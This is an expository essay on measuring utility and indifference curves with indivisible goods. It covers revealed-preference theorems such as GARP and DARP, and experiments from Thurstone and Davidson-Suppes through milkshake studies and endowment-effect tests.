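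Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, argued that Mosteller and Nogee's experiment didn't show utility to be cardinal. If four sums have utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the gap between the first two must equal the gap between the last two. This is a prediction about further choices, and Mosteller and Nogee didn't systematically test such predictions. In almost every question, participants also chose between gambling and not gambling, so any taste for gambling would distort the results. Participants might not have believed the stated odds, or might have given them the wrong weight.

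They ran their own experiment at Stanford with 19 male students hired for jobs such as stapling at $1 an hour. On arrival, each student could choose to gamble with two hours' wages instead. The researchers first needed an event that the students would treat as having an even chance. They settled on a die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, after finding that most students preferred to bet on one particular side of a coin.

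Two even-chance gambles have equal expected utility when the utilities of the two possible sums add up to the same total in each. The researchers gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for four more sums, one at a time, adjusting each until the student switched from one gamble to the other.

| Sum to find | First gamble | Second gamble | Utility if they tie | Result for one student |
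|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | win 6¢ or get c | lose 4¢ either way | −3 | lose 10¢ to 11¢ |
| d | get d or c | win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | 3 | win 11¢ to 12¢ |
| f | get d or f | win 6¢ or get c | −5 | lose 15¢ to 18¢ |
| g | get g or f | win 6¢ or lose 4¢ | 5 | win 14¢ to 18¢ |

The results are ranges because the students had to choose one of the gambles and the sums changed in whole cents. The ranges widen further down the table because each search uses the results of earlier ones.

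The critical part of the experiment tested the scale with further comparisons. For example, if the scale is right, an even chance of 6 cents or f must tie with an even chance of −4 cents or c, because both pairs of utilities add up to −4. Davidson and colleagues ran four such checks, and 15 of the 19 students passed all of them. Of the other four, two were reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

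This is better evidence for a cardinal scale than Mosteller and Nogee had, although the test was fairly lenient. A student passed a check if the new range contained the old one, and some ranges were wide. For one student, the loss with a utility of −5 could have been anything from 7 to 18 cents. The search for c was the only one that compared a gamble with a sure outcome. When the first check suggested that this had distorted c, the researchers changed c by a cent and started again. They did this for about a third of the students, so passing the first check is weaker evidence for those students.

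The scales were fairly stable. The researchers measured eight students again after a few days or weeks, and two of them a third time. The earlier and later ranges overlapped in 42 of 48 comparisons, including 23 in which they were identical. Four of the six comparisons with no overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

It is less clear whether the method would work for guitars and laptops. Both teams fixed the odds and adjusted the money. Mosteller and Nogee did so because people are more familiar with sums of money than with probabilities. A researcher with coarse prizes can't adjust them, so she must adjust the odds.

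Davidson and Suppes tried whole goods in 1955, when they asked seven music students to choose between gambles with classical records as prizes. Moscati reports that the students made so many intransitive choices that it was hard to find even an ordinal utility function, probably because most of them found the records too similar.

Most bets in the successful experiments were also for less than a dollar. Suppes himself said in 1961 that such studies were too fragile to support some of the claims people made for utility theory, and that researchers needed to study weightier decisions. By the 1970s, experimenters had gathered robust evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose.

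### Money

The researcher can avoid lotteries by offering cash. She asks whether the person would rather have the guitar or £160, then raises or lowers the sum depending on the answer. If the guitar is worth less than £320 to them, five questions determine its price to within £10. Chambers and colleagues use the same idea for gambles on money. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sum the person finds exactly as good as the gamble, and these sums form a utility function that can be recovered whenever the preferences can.

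Prices give the right order if we assume only that the person consistently prefers more money to less. Suppose the prices are £200 for the guitar, £300 for the bicycle and £400 for the laptop. To conclude that the guitar is worth half as much as the laptop, we must also assume that an extra pound is worth the same whichever bundle it comes with and however many pounds the person already has. If the utility of a sum of money were its square root, the guitar would be worth 71 per cent as much as the laptop.

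The researcher can test this assumption. If it holds, the guitar with £200 ties with the laptop, and the guitar with £1,200 ties with the laptop and £1,000. Someone who is short of money may well need £200 to accept the guitar instead of the laptop, but need more than £200 once they already have £1,000. The Stanford results suggest that the assumption can fail even for small sums. According to Moscati, only three of the 15 utility curves were roughly straight.

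Adding money also gives the coarse bundles neighbours, since a guitar with £50 is close to a guitar with £51. If the person always prefers more money, and there is no largest or smallest amount in the range, the preferences are locally strict. The recovery theorem for forced choices then applies to the bundles combined with money.

If the money is capped, even a dense set of options can fail to identify a preference. Suppose people can have up to £100 with either the guitar or the bicycle. One person is indifferent between the guitar with £100 and the bicycle with no money, while another strictly prefers the bicycle with no money. If the researcher tries sums as close to £100 as she likes with the guitar, but never exactly £100, the two people can give identical answers to all her questions. Chambers and colleagues prove that two continuous preferences that agree on a dense set of options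 must be the same if the options form a connected range, but warn that this may not hold otherwise. Here the guitar bundles and the bicycle bundles form two separate ranges.

### Copies

A third approach is to offer several copies of each item. Suppose the person prefers one laptop to one guitar, and every copy of an item is worth the same. If they prefer 32 guitars to 15 laptops, but 16 laptops to 32 guitars, a guitar must be worth between 15/32 and 16/32 of a laptop. In general, comparing n guitars with different numbers of laptops up to n determines the ratio of their values to within 1/n. If each question halves the remaining range, 32 guitars again take five questions. The uniqueness result by Suppes and Zanotti relies on unlimited copies in much the same way.

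This method needs neither probabilities nor money, but it assumes that every copy is worth the same, which is hard to accept for most goods. A second guitar is usually worth less to a player than the first, and the thirty-second may be a nuisance. A shop that resells guitars might value them all equally, but then the comparison measures their resale price. The researcher can test the assumption by doubling both sides. If it holds, someone who prefers one laptop to two guitars should also prefer two laptops to four guitars, but they may not if they have no use for a second laptop. The ratio from 32 guitars then compares the average guitar in a large stack with the average laptop in a smaller one, and is a poor measure of what one guitar is worth to someone who has none.

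## Revealed preference from purchases of indivisible goods

Economists who study consumers usually look at what people bought and at what prices, and rarely ask them to compare two bundles. A purchase is evidence that the buyer liked the chosen bundle at least as much as every other bundle the same money would have bought. Like a forced choice, it doesn't show whether the buyer strictly preferred that bundle or found another equally good. Prices can often settle this when goods are divisible, but they may not when goods are sold only whole.

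### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a researcher has a record of several purchases by one person. On occasion t, the prices are pₜ and the person buys the bundle xₜ. The bundle costs pₜ · xₜ, the sum of each good's price times its quantity, and the researcher treats this cost as the person's budget. A utility function U fits the record if, on every occasion t, U(xₜ) ≥ U(y) for every bundle y that costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ.

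A function that gives every bundle the same number always fits, just as total indifference fits any set of forced choices. To exclude it, economists usually assume local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to every bundle there is another that the person strictly prefers. Under this assumption, prices distinguish two kinds of evidence:

- If y costs no more than xₜ at prices pₜ, the person finds xₜ at least as good as y. This is written xₜ R y.
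- If y costs strictly less than xₜ, the person strictly prefers xₜ. This is written xₜ P y.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) extends Samuelson's rule from pairs of purchases to longer chains. It rules out any chain of purchases x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ in which xₖ P x₁. Under GARP, if a chain of purchases shows that one bundle is at least as good as a second, the person never buys the second when the first would have cost less.

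In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that this axiom captures everything utility maximization implies for such data. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the theorem for a finite record of purchases of divisible goods. The following four claims are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference fits the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
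3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of occasions s and t.
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function fits the record.

The numbers in the third claim are enough to construct a utility function. The number uₜ is the utility of xₜ, the bundle bought on occasion t, and λₜ is the utility of an extra pound on that occasion. The function gives each bundle x the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ pₜ · (x − xₜ). A bundle that costs no more than xₜ on occasion t gets at most uₜ, so xₜ was the best purchase available. Linear programming finds the numbers if they exist, as it does for additive utilities.

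A concave function assigns a halfway mixture of two bundles a value at least as high as the average of their two values. The constructed function is always concave because it is the minimum of several linear functions. So if purchases at fixed unit prices fit some increasing utility function, they also fit a concave one.

The step from the first claim to the second depends on the goods being divisible. Suppose someone spends £3 on x when y costs £2. Every bundle close enough to y also costs less than £3. By local non-satiation, one of these bundles, z, is strictly better than y. The person could have bought z but chose x, so x is at least as good as z and therefore strictly better than y. This argument fails if the shop sells only whole units and the £1 left after buying y is too little to buy another unit of anything.

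### A buyer with vouchers

A shop sells only guitars and bicycles, and a buyer has a £300 voucher that gives no change. Guitars cost £200 and bicycles £300, and the buyer takes a bicycle. A month later the buyer has another £300 voucher, but guitars now cost £300 and bicycles £200, and the buyer takes a guitar. In hundreds of pounds, the prices of guitars and bicycles are (2, 3) and then (3, 2), with a budget of 3 each time.

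These purchases violate GARP, because the buyer took the bicycle when the guitar was cheaper and the guitar when the bicycle was cheaper. If the shop sold fractions of goods, this would be hard to defend, because the first voucher would have bought one and a half guitars and the second one and a half bicycles. The buyer would have to find a bicycle at least as good as one and a half guitars, and a guitar at least as good as one and a half bicycles.

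If the goods are sold only in whole units, each voucher could buy only a guitar, a bicycle or nothing. A buyer who finds the guitar and the bicycle equally good, and has no use for the change, maximizes utility both times. Dziewulski and colleagues give an example with the same numbers and note that a simple utility function, the total number of items, fits it.

Suppose a buyer chooses a guitar when a bicycle is also affordable, and on another occasion chooses the bicycle when the guitar is affordable. If the buyer had the same utility function both times, any function that fits the choices must give the two goods the same value. A single forced choice can't reveal such a tie.

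### Cost efficiency and an outside good

Polisson and Quah (2013), in *Revealed Preference in a Discrete Consumption Space*, keep GARP but add an assumption about the buyer. Researchers usually observe only some of the things people buy. Suppose the buyer also spends money on petrol, which researchers don't observe. Petrol is available in any quantity, and more of it always makes the buyer better off. If a cheaper bundle were at least as good as the chosen one, the buyer would have been better off buying the cheaper bundle and spending the difference on petrol.

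Such a buyer is cost-efficient, meaning they never pay more than they need to for a given level of utility. Any bundle that costs less than the chosen one must therefore be strictly worse, so the buyer's choices satisfy GARP even when the goods under study come only in whole units.

If the two vouchers are replaced with £300 in cash, a buyer who is indifferent between the guitar and the bicycle takes whichever costs £200 and spends the other £100 on petrol. Someone who pays £300 both times violates GARP, and the violation now shows that they aren't maximizing a utility function of this kind.

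This approach assumes that how much petrol a buyer has does not affect how they rank bundles of guitars and bicycles. Polisson and Quah point out that any attempt to infer preferences from a subset of goods already relies on a similar assumption. Fujishige and Yang instead assume cost efficiency directly in *On Revealed Preference and Indivisibilities*.

Conversely, any record that satisfies GARP fits a buyer who maximizes the utility of the bundle plus the amount of the outside good, but the price of the outside good may have to change between purchases. If it stays constant, the data must meet a stronger condition called cyclical monotonicity. Suppose a person buys a guitar for £100 when a bicycle costs £200, and later buys a bicycle for £500 when a guitar costs £300. This satisfies GARP because the bicycle cost more than the person spent the first time. But if an extra pound always has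 the same value to them, the first purchase implies that a bicycle is worth at most £100 more than a guitar, while the second implies that it is worth at least £200 more. Cash purchases can therefore measure differences in utility only if an extra pound always has the same value to the buyer, which researchers must also assume when they ask for prices directly.

### A weaker axiom for whole units

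The voucher buyer has no outside good. For cases like this, *Afriat's Theorem for Indivisible Goods* (Forges and Iehlé, 2013) weakens GARP to the discrete axiom of revealed preference (DARP). Suppose a chain of purchases shows that x is at least as good as x′. DARP requires that, when the person bought x′, they could not have afforded x plus one more unit of every good. GARP requires that they could not have afforded x plus any extra amount of every good, however small, so any record that satisfies GARP also satisfies DARP.

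Forges and Iehlé prove that a record satisfies DARP exactly when it fits a utility function in which having more of every good raises utility and a bundle that is a weighted average of others is at least as good as the worst of them. Such a function may give no extra value to a second guitar without a second bicycle. If every additional item is worth something, the record must satisfy a stronger axiom, DARP*, which adds only one unit of the cheapest good.

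The voucher buyer passes both tests. When they chose the bicycle, the guitar was the cheapest item, so a guitar plus one more of the cheapest item was two guitars. When they chose the guitar, the corresponding bundle was two bicycles. Each bundle cost £400, which was more than the £300 voucher covered.

A record of purchases can satisfy DARP but not DARP*. In an example from Forges and Iehlé, a person buys 5 units of one good and 4 of another at prices of 1 and 3.2, and later buys 7 and 3 at prices of 3 and 2. The person could afford both bundles on both occasions, so any utility function that fits must rate the two bundles equally. But the first budget, 17.8, would also have covered 8 and 3 units, which cost 17.6. If an extra unit of the first good is worth anything, this bundle is better than the 7 and 3 units, and therefore better than the 5 and 4 units the person bought.

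A person's budget may also be larger than the amount they spend. Suppose the shop recorded that the voucher buyer spent £300 each time, but the first voucher was for £400. The buyer therefore chose one bicycle when they could have afforded two guitars. If they place any value on a second guitar, they must strictly prefer the bicycle to one guitar, which contradicts their later purchase. With divisible goods, a non-satiated buyer would spend the whole £400, so the researcher would see the true budget. Forges and Iehlé extend their tests to buyers with unspent money, and the tests become more demanding as the assumed budgets grow.

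### Choices from any finite list

People also choose from lists that aren't set by a budget, such as a catalogue or a pair of bundles in an experiment. *Revealed preference theory for finite choice sets* (Cosaert and Demuynck, 2013) provides tests for any finite lists of bundles. If a person chooses A from a list that includes B, they find A at least as good as B. If B contains everything in C and something more, and every item is worth having, they must strictly prefer A to C. The tests check for chains of these preferences that return to the starting bundle and include a strict preference.

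For the guitar, bicycle and laptop, this removes some of the ambiguity of forced choices. Suppose someone chooses l over gb but g over l. If every item is worth having, gb is strictly better than g, so l must be strictly better than g, which contradicts their second choice even though neither choice alone showed a strict preference. A cycle among g, b and l would still prove nothing. In the original example, two of the nine answers must reflect strict preferences. The person prefers gl to b because gl is better than l, which is at least as good as b, and they prefer bl to g for a similar reason. Any of the other seven could conceal a tie.

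With arbitrary lists, a person's choices can fit an increasing utility function without fitting a concave one. Consider a parent of four children who wants to give every child the same thing. The parent chooses four guitars over a set of three guitars and three bicycles, and also chooses four bicycles over that mixed set. A utility function that assigns a high value to four of a kind fits both choices.

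No increasing concave utility function can make four guitars alone and four bicycles alone each at least as good as three guitars and three bicycles. Two of each is halfway between the first two sets, so concavity would make it at least as good as the worse of them, and therefore at least as good as three of each. But an increasing function ranks three of each above two of each.

At ordinary unit prices, the parent's choices would have failed the test for an increasing utility function too. If four guitars cost at least as much as three guitars and three bicycles, a guitar costs at least as much as three bicycles. The parent could then have bought twelve bicycles for the price of four guitars. On the other occasion, the parent could similarly have bought twelve guitars for the price of four bicycles. Someone who always wants more of each would not choose four guitars over twelve bicycles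 and also four bicycles over twelve guitars. The short lists leave out these alternatives, so concavity becomes a separate assumption.

Bulk discounts and other non-linear prices can have the same effect. Quah and Tang (2026), in *Revealed Convex Preference*, give a test of whether choices in such cases fit a preference under which a mixture of two options is always at least as good as the worse one. They also prove that GARP remains sufficient if every mixture of two unaffordable bundles is unaffordable.

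Cosaert and Demuynck applied four tests to data from an experiment by Bruyneel and colleagues. In that experiment, 100 children aged about 5 to 11 each made nine choices, each from seven bundles of grapes, mandarins and letter biscuits. Cosaert and Demuynck also simulated 1,000 sets of random choices to see how often they would pass each test.

| Assumption about utility | Children who passed | Random sets that passed |
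|---|---|---|
| Rises with more of every good | 71% | 29.5% |
| Rises with more of every good, and is concave | 55% | 12.1% |
| Rises with more of any good | 43% | 7.2% |
| Rises with more of any good, and is concave | 40% | 6.7% |

The children's choices were far from random, but whether they count as consistent depends heavily on the assumption. Many of the failures may come from children who didn't want another mandarin. The two pass rates differ most in the second row, and almost as much in the first.

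In an experiment by Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 128 children and undergraduates each made 11 choices from lists of bundles of crisps and juice. The lists were close enough to ordinary budgets that GARP and both tests in the last two rows gave the same pass rate, 55 per cent. Under the weakest assumption, 83 per cent of participants passed, compared with about 10 per cent of random sets of choices.

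### How many utility functions fit

If a record of purchases passes one of these tests, some utility function of the stated kind fits it, and usually many do. Suppose someone buys one scoop of coffee and two of sugar when coffee costs £2 a scoop and sugar £1. Later the prices are reversed, and they buy two scoops of coffee and one of sugar. They spend £4 each time, and the bundle they didn't buy would have cost £5, so neither purchase reveals anything about how they rank the two bundles.

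If λ is 1 for both purchases, Afriat's inequalities require only that the two bundles' utilities differ by no more than 1. If the first bundle's utility is 0, the second's could be 1, 0 or −1. Each value gives a utility function that fits both purchases, but the three functions rank the second bundle above the first, level with it and below it, respectively.

This holds for any record that satisfies GARP. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) notes that if no chain of purchases shows one bundle to be at least as good as another, some preference that fits the record ranks the other strictly higher. More purchases can settle such comparisons, and with dense options they can recover the whole order in the limit, but indivisible goods restrict which comparisons a shop's prices can generate. The voucher buyer's two purchases show that a guitar and a bicycle are equally good, but not whether having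 both is barely better than having one or ten times as good, because both together cost £500 and neither voucher could cover that.

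## Measuring indifference curves with whole goods

An indifference curve on a graph of two goods joins bundles that a person finds equally good. Its slope is the rate at which the person would give up one good for a little more of the other. All of the curves, ordered from worse to better, give the person's whole ranking of bundles.

In the running example, no two of the eight bundles tie, so each indifference curve is a single point. A researcher could still draw a line from the guitar to some fraction of a bicycle, but the person's answers don't determine which fraction. Suppose the value of part of a bicycle were proportional to its size. The guitar would then tie with two thirds of a bicycle if g = 2 and b = 3, but with about a fiftieth of one if g = 0.02 and b = 0.99. Both sets of values fit all 28 answers, and nobody can check either line by offering the person part of a bicycle.

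Allowing extra copies of each good helps only a little in measuring indifference curves. Suppose each guitar is worth 2 and each bicycle is worth 3, however many the person already has. Then three guitars tie with two bicycles, but no other whole bundle of guitars and bicycles lies on that curve. If each bicycle is instead worth √2 guitars, no two different bundles ever tie, however many copies the person can have.

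Pareto imagined finding an indifference curve by experiment, offering a person two bundles and changing one until the person could no longer choose. That person might be undecided rather than indifferent, in which case there would be no curve to find. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, points out that Pareto's test involved no real person or bundles. The first real attempt came in 1930.

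### Thurstone's hats and shoes

Louis Leon Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, worked on measuring attitudes. In *The Measurement of Value*, he traces the experiment to conversations with his friend Henry Schultz, a mathematical economist. He published the results in 1931 and reported detailed data for one person, a research assistant in his laboratory.

Thurstone started from a reference bundle, such as 8 hats and 8 pairs of shoes, and asked his subject to compare it with more than 200 other combinations of hats and shoes, in random order. He marked each combination on a graph with a plus if she preferred it to the reference bundle and a minus if she preferred the reference bundle. He then drew a smooth curve through the reference bundle that kept the pluses above it and the minuses below it as far as possible, and discounted the answers that fell on the wrong side. He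 is better known for a model in which people's judgements vary randomly from one occasion to the next, so he probably expected a few such answers.

To choose the shape of the curve, he assumed that the satisfaction from a good grows with the logarithm of its quantity, and that the satisfactions from different goods add up. A curve for hats and shoes then has the equation

k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂ = constant,

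where x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of hats and pairs of shoes, and k₁ and k₂ measure how much the person cares about each. The logarithm implies that the wish for one more hat is inversely proportional to the number of hats she already has.

To see how closely whole hats and pairs of shoes can locate such a curve, suppose k₁ and k₂ are equal. The curve through 8 hats and 8 pairs then contains every point where the two quantities multiply to 64.

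| Hats | Most pairs of shoes she would reject | Fewest pairs she would prefer | Where the curve passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 13 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 10 | 11 | 10.7 |
| 7 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 6 | 7 | 6.4 |

Her answers place the curve between two neighbouring whole numbers of pairs, and the equation determines where it lies between them. A gap of one pair is fairly small when the quantities are around 8 or 10, but a gap of one is the entire range for each good in a list with at most one guitar and one bicycle.

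Thurstone drew four curves for hats and shoes and four for hats and overcoats, and estimated the k's from them. Only the ratios of the k's affect the curves, because doubling all the k's leaves every curve unchanged. With three goods, the ratios for two pairs determine the ratio for the third. If a hat has half the k of a pair of shoes and a fifth of the k of an overcoat, the shoes must have two fifths of the k of the overcoat. Thurstone compared his prediction for shoes and overcoats with a new set of choices between them, and found the agreement quite satisfactory.

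The prediction could have failed, so this was a real test. But the result supports the shape of the curves much more than it supports the logarithm, because the utility function x₁^k₁ × x₂^k₂ would give exactly the same curves. Thurstone could infer a law of satisfaction from the curves only because he had already assumed that satisfactions from different goods add up.

### Wallis and Friedman's objections

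Economists were unenthusiastic about the experiment. When Thurstone presented it to the Econometric Society in 1932, the statistician Mordecai Ezekiel objected that people's answers can differ from what they do. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman developed this objection in 1942, in a volume in memory of Schultz.

They pointed out flaws in how Thurstone had estimated the k's, but their main complaint was that the assistant never received any hats. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, quotes their argument at length. They doubted that someone in such an artificial situation could know what she would choose in a real one. They thought she would instead, in good faith, organize her answers into a system and produce "plausible but spurious results". If they were right, the neatness of Thurstone's curves is no evidence that the curves describe her preferences, because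 a person who invents a rule and sticks to it will also give neat answers.

Wallis and Friedman then considered whether real goods would solve the problem. They imagined offering a child combinations of sweets and ice cream and requiring the child to eat what it chose. The experimenter would have to repeat the same offer day after day so that the child could learn from experience. The child might also switch choices just for variety, so the experimenter might have to wait between different offers. All this would produce only one observation, and the child's tastes would change before the experimenter had enough observations to draw a curve. They concluded that a satisfactory experiment was probably impossible.

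The problem is worse for durable goods such as guitars and laptops. A child who eats an ice cream on Monday can want another on Tuesday, but someone who receives a guitar on Monday still has it on Tuesday, so the next guitar they are offered would be a second one.

### Breakfasts, pens and pastries

Stephen Rousseas and Albert Hart of Columbia University tried to answer these objections in 1951. They thought Thurstone's long series of questions would probably strain a person too much to produce valid evidence. They asked many people a few questions each, so that nobody's tastes had time to change. Each student in a graduate sociology class ranked three breakfasts with different amounts of scrambled eggs and bacon, and stated an ideal combination. They ran the experiment with 67 students and repeated it a month later with 64, of whom 54 had taken part before.

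A ranking of three breakfasts doesn't determine an indifference curve, so Rousseas and Hart made two further assumptions. They assumed that the line between a student's second and third choices approximated a piece of an indifference curve, and that the students had similar tastes, which let them join the pieces into one map. But each student had ranked the second breakfast above the third, so the line joined two bundles that the student did not consider equally good. Moscati adds that some students ranked the same breakfasts differently, which is hard to reconcile with similar tastes, and that the method of joining the pieces looks arbitrary.

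Rousseas and Hart wrote that each student was obliged to eat everything he chose, but it's unclear whether anyone ate breakfast. Roth and Moscati both suspect that the students were only asked to imagine having to eat the food, although the next researchers to attempt the experiment took the requirement literally.

In 1969, Kenneth MacCrimmon and Masanao Toda published a study in which seven undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, drew indifference curves for money and pens, and then for money and French pastries, in sessions on two consecutive days. As in Thurstone's experiment, each student compared a reference bundle with others, but MacCrimmon and Toda inferred more from each answer. If a student preferred a bundle to the reference bundle, they assumed that the student would also prefer any bundle with at least as much of both goods. If the student rejected a bundle,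 they assumed that the student would also reject any bundle with no more of either good. (They used a weaker assumption for pastries, since people can have too many.) A few comparisons left only a narrow band in which the curve could lie, and the student then drew the curve inside it by hand.

MacCrimmon and Toda gave the students a reason to draw the curve carefully by telling them that a bundle would be picked at random afterwards. The student would get that bundle if it lay above the curve, and the reference bundle if it lay below. A student who drew the curve too low could end up with something worse than the reference bundle, and one who drew it too high could miss something better. The best strategy is to draw the true curve, whatever one's attitude to risk.

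This design answered most of Wallis and Friedman's objections. The goods were real, the students had to eat the pastries on the spot, and the comparisons took hours rather than months. Nobody received anything until the end of the second session, so earlier winnings couldn't affect later choices.

Each student drew seven curves for pens and four for pastries. The pen curves all sloped downwards, and no student's pen curves crossed. Most had the usual textbook shape, in which a person who has more pens gives up less money for another one, but two students drew curves that partly bent the other way. The pastry curves turned upwards beyond some number of pastries, because the students then wanted to be paid to eat another. Three students' pastry curves ran together at one end, which violates transitivity because two bundles that the student considered unequal would both tie with the same third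 bundle.

MacCrimmon and Toda attributed these exceptions to carelessness and the difficulty of drawing small differences. Moscati is more critical because the researchers had explained to the students why curves shouldn't cross and had let them correct their drawings. Without this help there would probably have been more exceptions, so the absence of crossings is weak evidence about the students' preferences before the explanation.

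Pens are a coarse good, but these indifference curves were still meaningful because the other good was money. For each whole number of pens, the student could find, to within a small coin, the sum that made the bundle exactly as desirable as the reference bundle. The part of the line between three pens and four was drawn in, not measured. The same experiment with pens and staplers would have produced a few scattered points at best.

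### Milkshakes by the millilitre

In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, Pastor-Bernier, Volkmann and colleagues (2020) tested 24 participants using two milkshakes as the goods, one high in fat and low in sugar, the other high in sugar and low in fat. Pumps delivered both through tubes into the participant's mouth, in amounts controlled to the millilitre.

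Each choice was between a reference bundle and a variable bundle. The reference bundle contained only the sugary milkshake (2, 5 or 8 ml). The variable bundle contained a fixed amount of the fatty milkshake and one of seven amounts of the sugary one. Participants faced each of the seven pairs six times, in random order, and the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of times they chose the variable bundle. The researchers counted the two bundles as equally good at the amount of sugary milkshake where this curve crossed one half. Suppose the reference bundle has 5 ml of the sugary milkshake, and the curve crosses one half when the variable bundle has 1 ml of the fatty milkshake and 2 ml of the sugary one. The participant would then give up 3 ml of the sugary milkshake for 1 ml of the fatty one.

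Each point took 42 choices. A curve consisted of the reference bundle and four such points, so three curves took 504 choices, or about 55 minutes. Participants received the milkshakes they had chosen in only about one in five trials, selected at random, which kept them from getting full.

The researchers then fitted a hyperbola to the five points of each curve. No participant's three curves overlapped, although the margins of error overlapped for four participants. For 18 of the 24 participants, the curves bent in the usual way, meaning that these participants were indifferent between a mixture of the two milkshakes and larger amounts of either one alone. Most participants valued the fatty milkshake about three times as much per millilitre as the sugary one.

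A separate bidding task provides better evidence than the fit of the hyperbolas. A few days later, the same people bid for the 15 bundles on their own curves, with a fresh 20 pence on each trial. They bid against a random number. If their bid was at least as high, they got the milkshakes and paid the random number rather than their bid, so it was best to bid what the bundle was worth to them. All 24 bid more for bundles on higher curves. Only three bid significantly different amounts for bundles on the same curve, which should be worth the same to them.

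Pastor-Bernier and colleagues always measured points along the curve in the same direction, and acknowledge that the opposite direction or a random order might have given somewhat different points. They found nobody who cared about only one of the two milkshakes, but they had excluded people who valued one at more than three times the other, which would have removed any such person.

Like Thurstone, they used an equation to fill the gaps between their points. Their hyperbola can be tested in those gaps by setting the pumps to an amount between two of the points and asking the participant to choose. The same equation fitted to guitars and bicycles would also make predictions about fractions of them, but nobody could test those predictions because a participant can't be offered a fraction of a guitar or bicycle.

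### Mugs and chocolate

All these experiments assume that the rate at which a person trades one good for another doesn't depend on which good they start with. Jack Knetsch tested this with two coarse goods in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves* (1989). He gave some students a coffee mug, then offered to exchange it for a large bar of Swiss chocolate. He gave others the chocolate and offered the mug in exchange. A third group started with nothing and chose between the two.

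| What the students started with | Number of students | Share who ended with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| The mug | 76 | 89% |
| Nothing | 55 | 56% |
| The chocolate | 87 | 10% |

About nine in ten students kept whatever they had been given. If the starting point made no difference, the three percentages should have been about the same. Knetsch concluded that indifference curves are not reversible. A person may refuse to trade the mug for the chocolate and also refuse the reverse trade, so a curve measured in one direction can't predict choices in the other.

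On the weak reading of a forced choice, these refusals alone don't contradict a fixed utility function. A student who found the mug and the chocolate equally good could refuse to trade either for the other, to save the trouble. But for this to explain the results, nearly everyone would have to be close to indifferent between two quite different objects.

A second experiment makes this explanation harder to accept. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe it in *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*. Knetsch gave some people five pens and others $4.50, then made each person a series of offers to exchange pens for money. The line between the offers a person accepted and those they rejected gave an indifference curve. Knetsch averaged the curves within each group, and the two average curves crossed.

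If one person's indifference curves cross, that person's preferences are inconsistent. On one side of the crossing, a bundle on one curve has more of both goods than some bundle on the other. The person is indifferent between each of these bundles and the one at the crossing, so by transitivity they should be indifferent between the two, even though one is better. Knetsch's curves came from two groups, so the crossing doesn't show that any individual's preferences are inconsistent, but it does mean that no single indifference map describes both groups, even though they differed only in what they started with.

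Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler blamed the procedure in *Exchange Asymmetries Incorrectly Interpreted as Evidence of Endowment Effect Theory and Prospect Theory?* (2007). When an experimenter hands someone a mug and calls it a gift, the person may take this as a sign that the mug is better, or may feel awkward about giving it back in public. Plott and Zeiler ran similar exchanges with mugs and pens. When they made clear that chance had decided who got which item, avoided language that might suggest an item's value, and let people choose in private, the difference between the groups disappeared.

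Experience may matter too. In *Neoclassical Theory versus Prospect Theory* (2004), John List offered mugs and chocolate at a sports card market. Visitors with little trading experience tended to keep what he gave them, but experienced dealers did not. This fits Wallis and Friedman's suspicion that a person's first response is only the start of a process of trial and error.

Plott and Zeiler's results make it doubtful that ownership by itself changes people's tastes. But an indifference curve measured by Knetsch's procedure is still unreliable, because whatever the cause, the procedure gives different results for the same pair of goods depending on which good people start with. A researcher who asks about the guitar and the bicycle should avoid giving people either one first. If she can't, she needs to test both starting points and let the utility of a bundle depend on what the person already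 has.

### The Austrian objection

Economists of the Austrian school, who build their theory from the logic of individual action, reject indifference curves. Murray Rothbard argued in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* (1956) that economists may attribute to people only the preferences that their actions demonstrate. Choosing one thing over another demonstrates a preference, and a truly indifferent person would have no reason to take either. Rothbard wrote in the section headed *Utility Theory* that choice "can only demonstrate one alternative being preferred to another". He also objected to the smoothness of the curves, because people act on units large enough to notice, not on infinitely small steps.

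The obvious counterexample is someone who tosses a coin to choose between two equally good things. Rothbard replied that if the person follows the toss and takes the left-hand one, they ranked it higher at the moment of action.

Rothbard's reply makes the claim true by definition, but it implies that someone who takes the guitar after one toss and the bicycle after the next must have changed their preference in between. If preferences can change whenever someone tosses a coin, a researcher can't combine answers a person gives at different moments. The nine answers in the running example would then show nine separate preferences and no ranking. Rothbard accepted something close to this, since he criticized Samuelson's revealed preference for assuming that tastes stay constant from one choice to the next.

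Robert Nozick, in *On Austrian Methodology* (1977), argued that the Austrians themselves need the concept of indifference. Their law of diminishing marginal utility holds that each further unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. Two objects count as units of the same good for a person only if the person doesn't mind which one they get. Suppose a shop has ten identical guitars and a customer takes the one nearest the door. If this demonstrates that she prefers that guitar to the other nine, then the ten are not units of one good, and the law does not apply to her second guitar.

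Walter Block replied in 1980 that the units are interchangeable only until someone has to choose among them, and that the choice then shows a preference for one. He keeps Rothbard's definition but concedes that a person can regard two things as equally good before acting, which is enough for a utility function to give them the same number.

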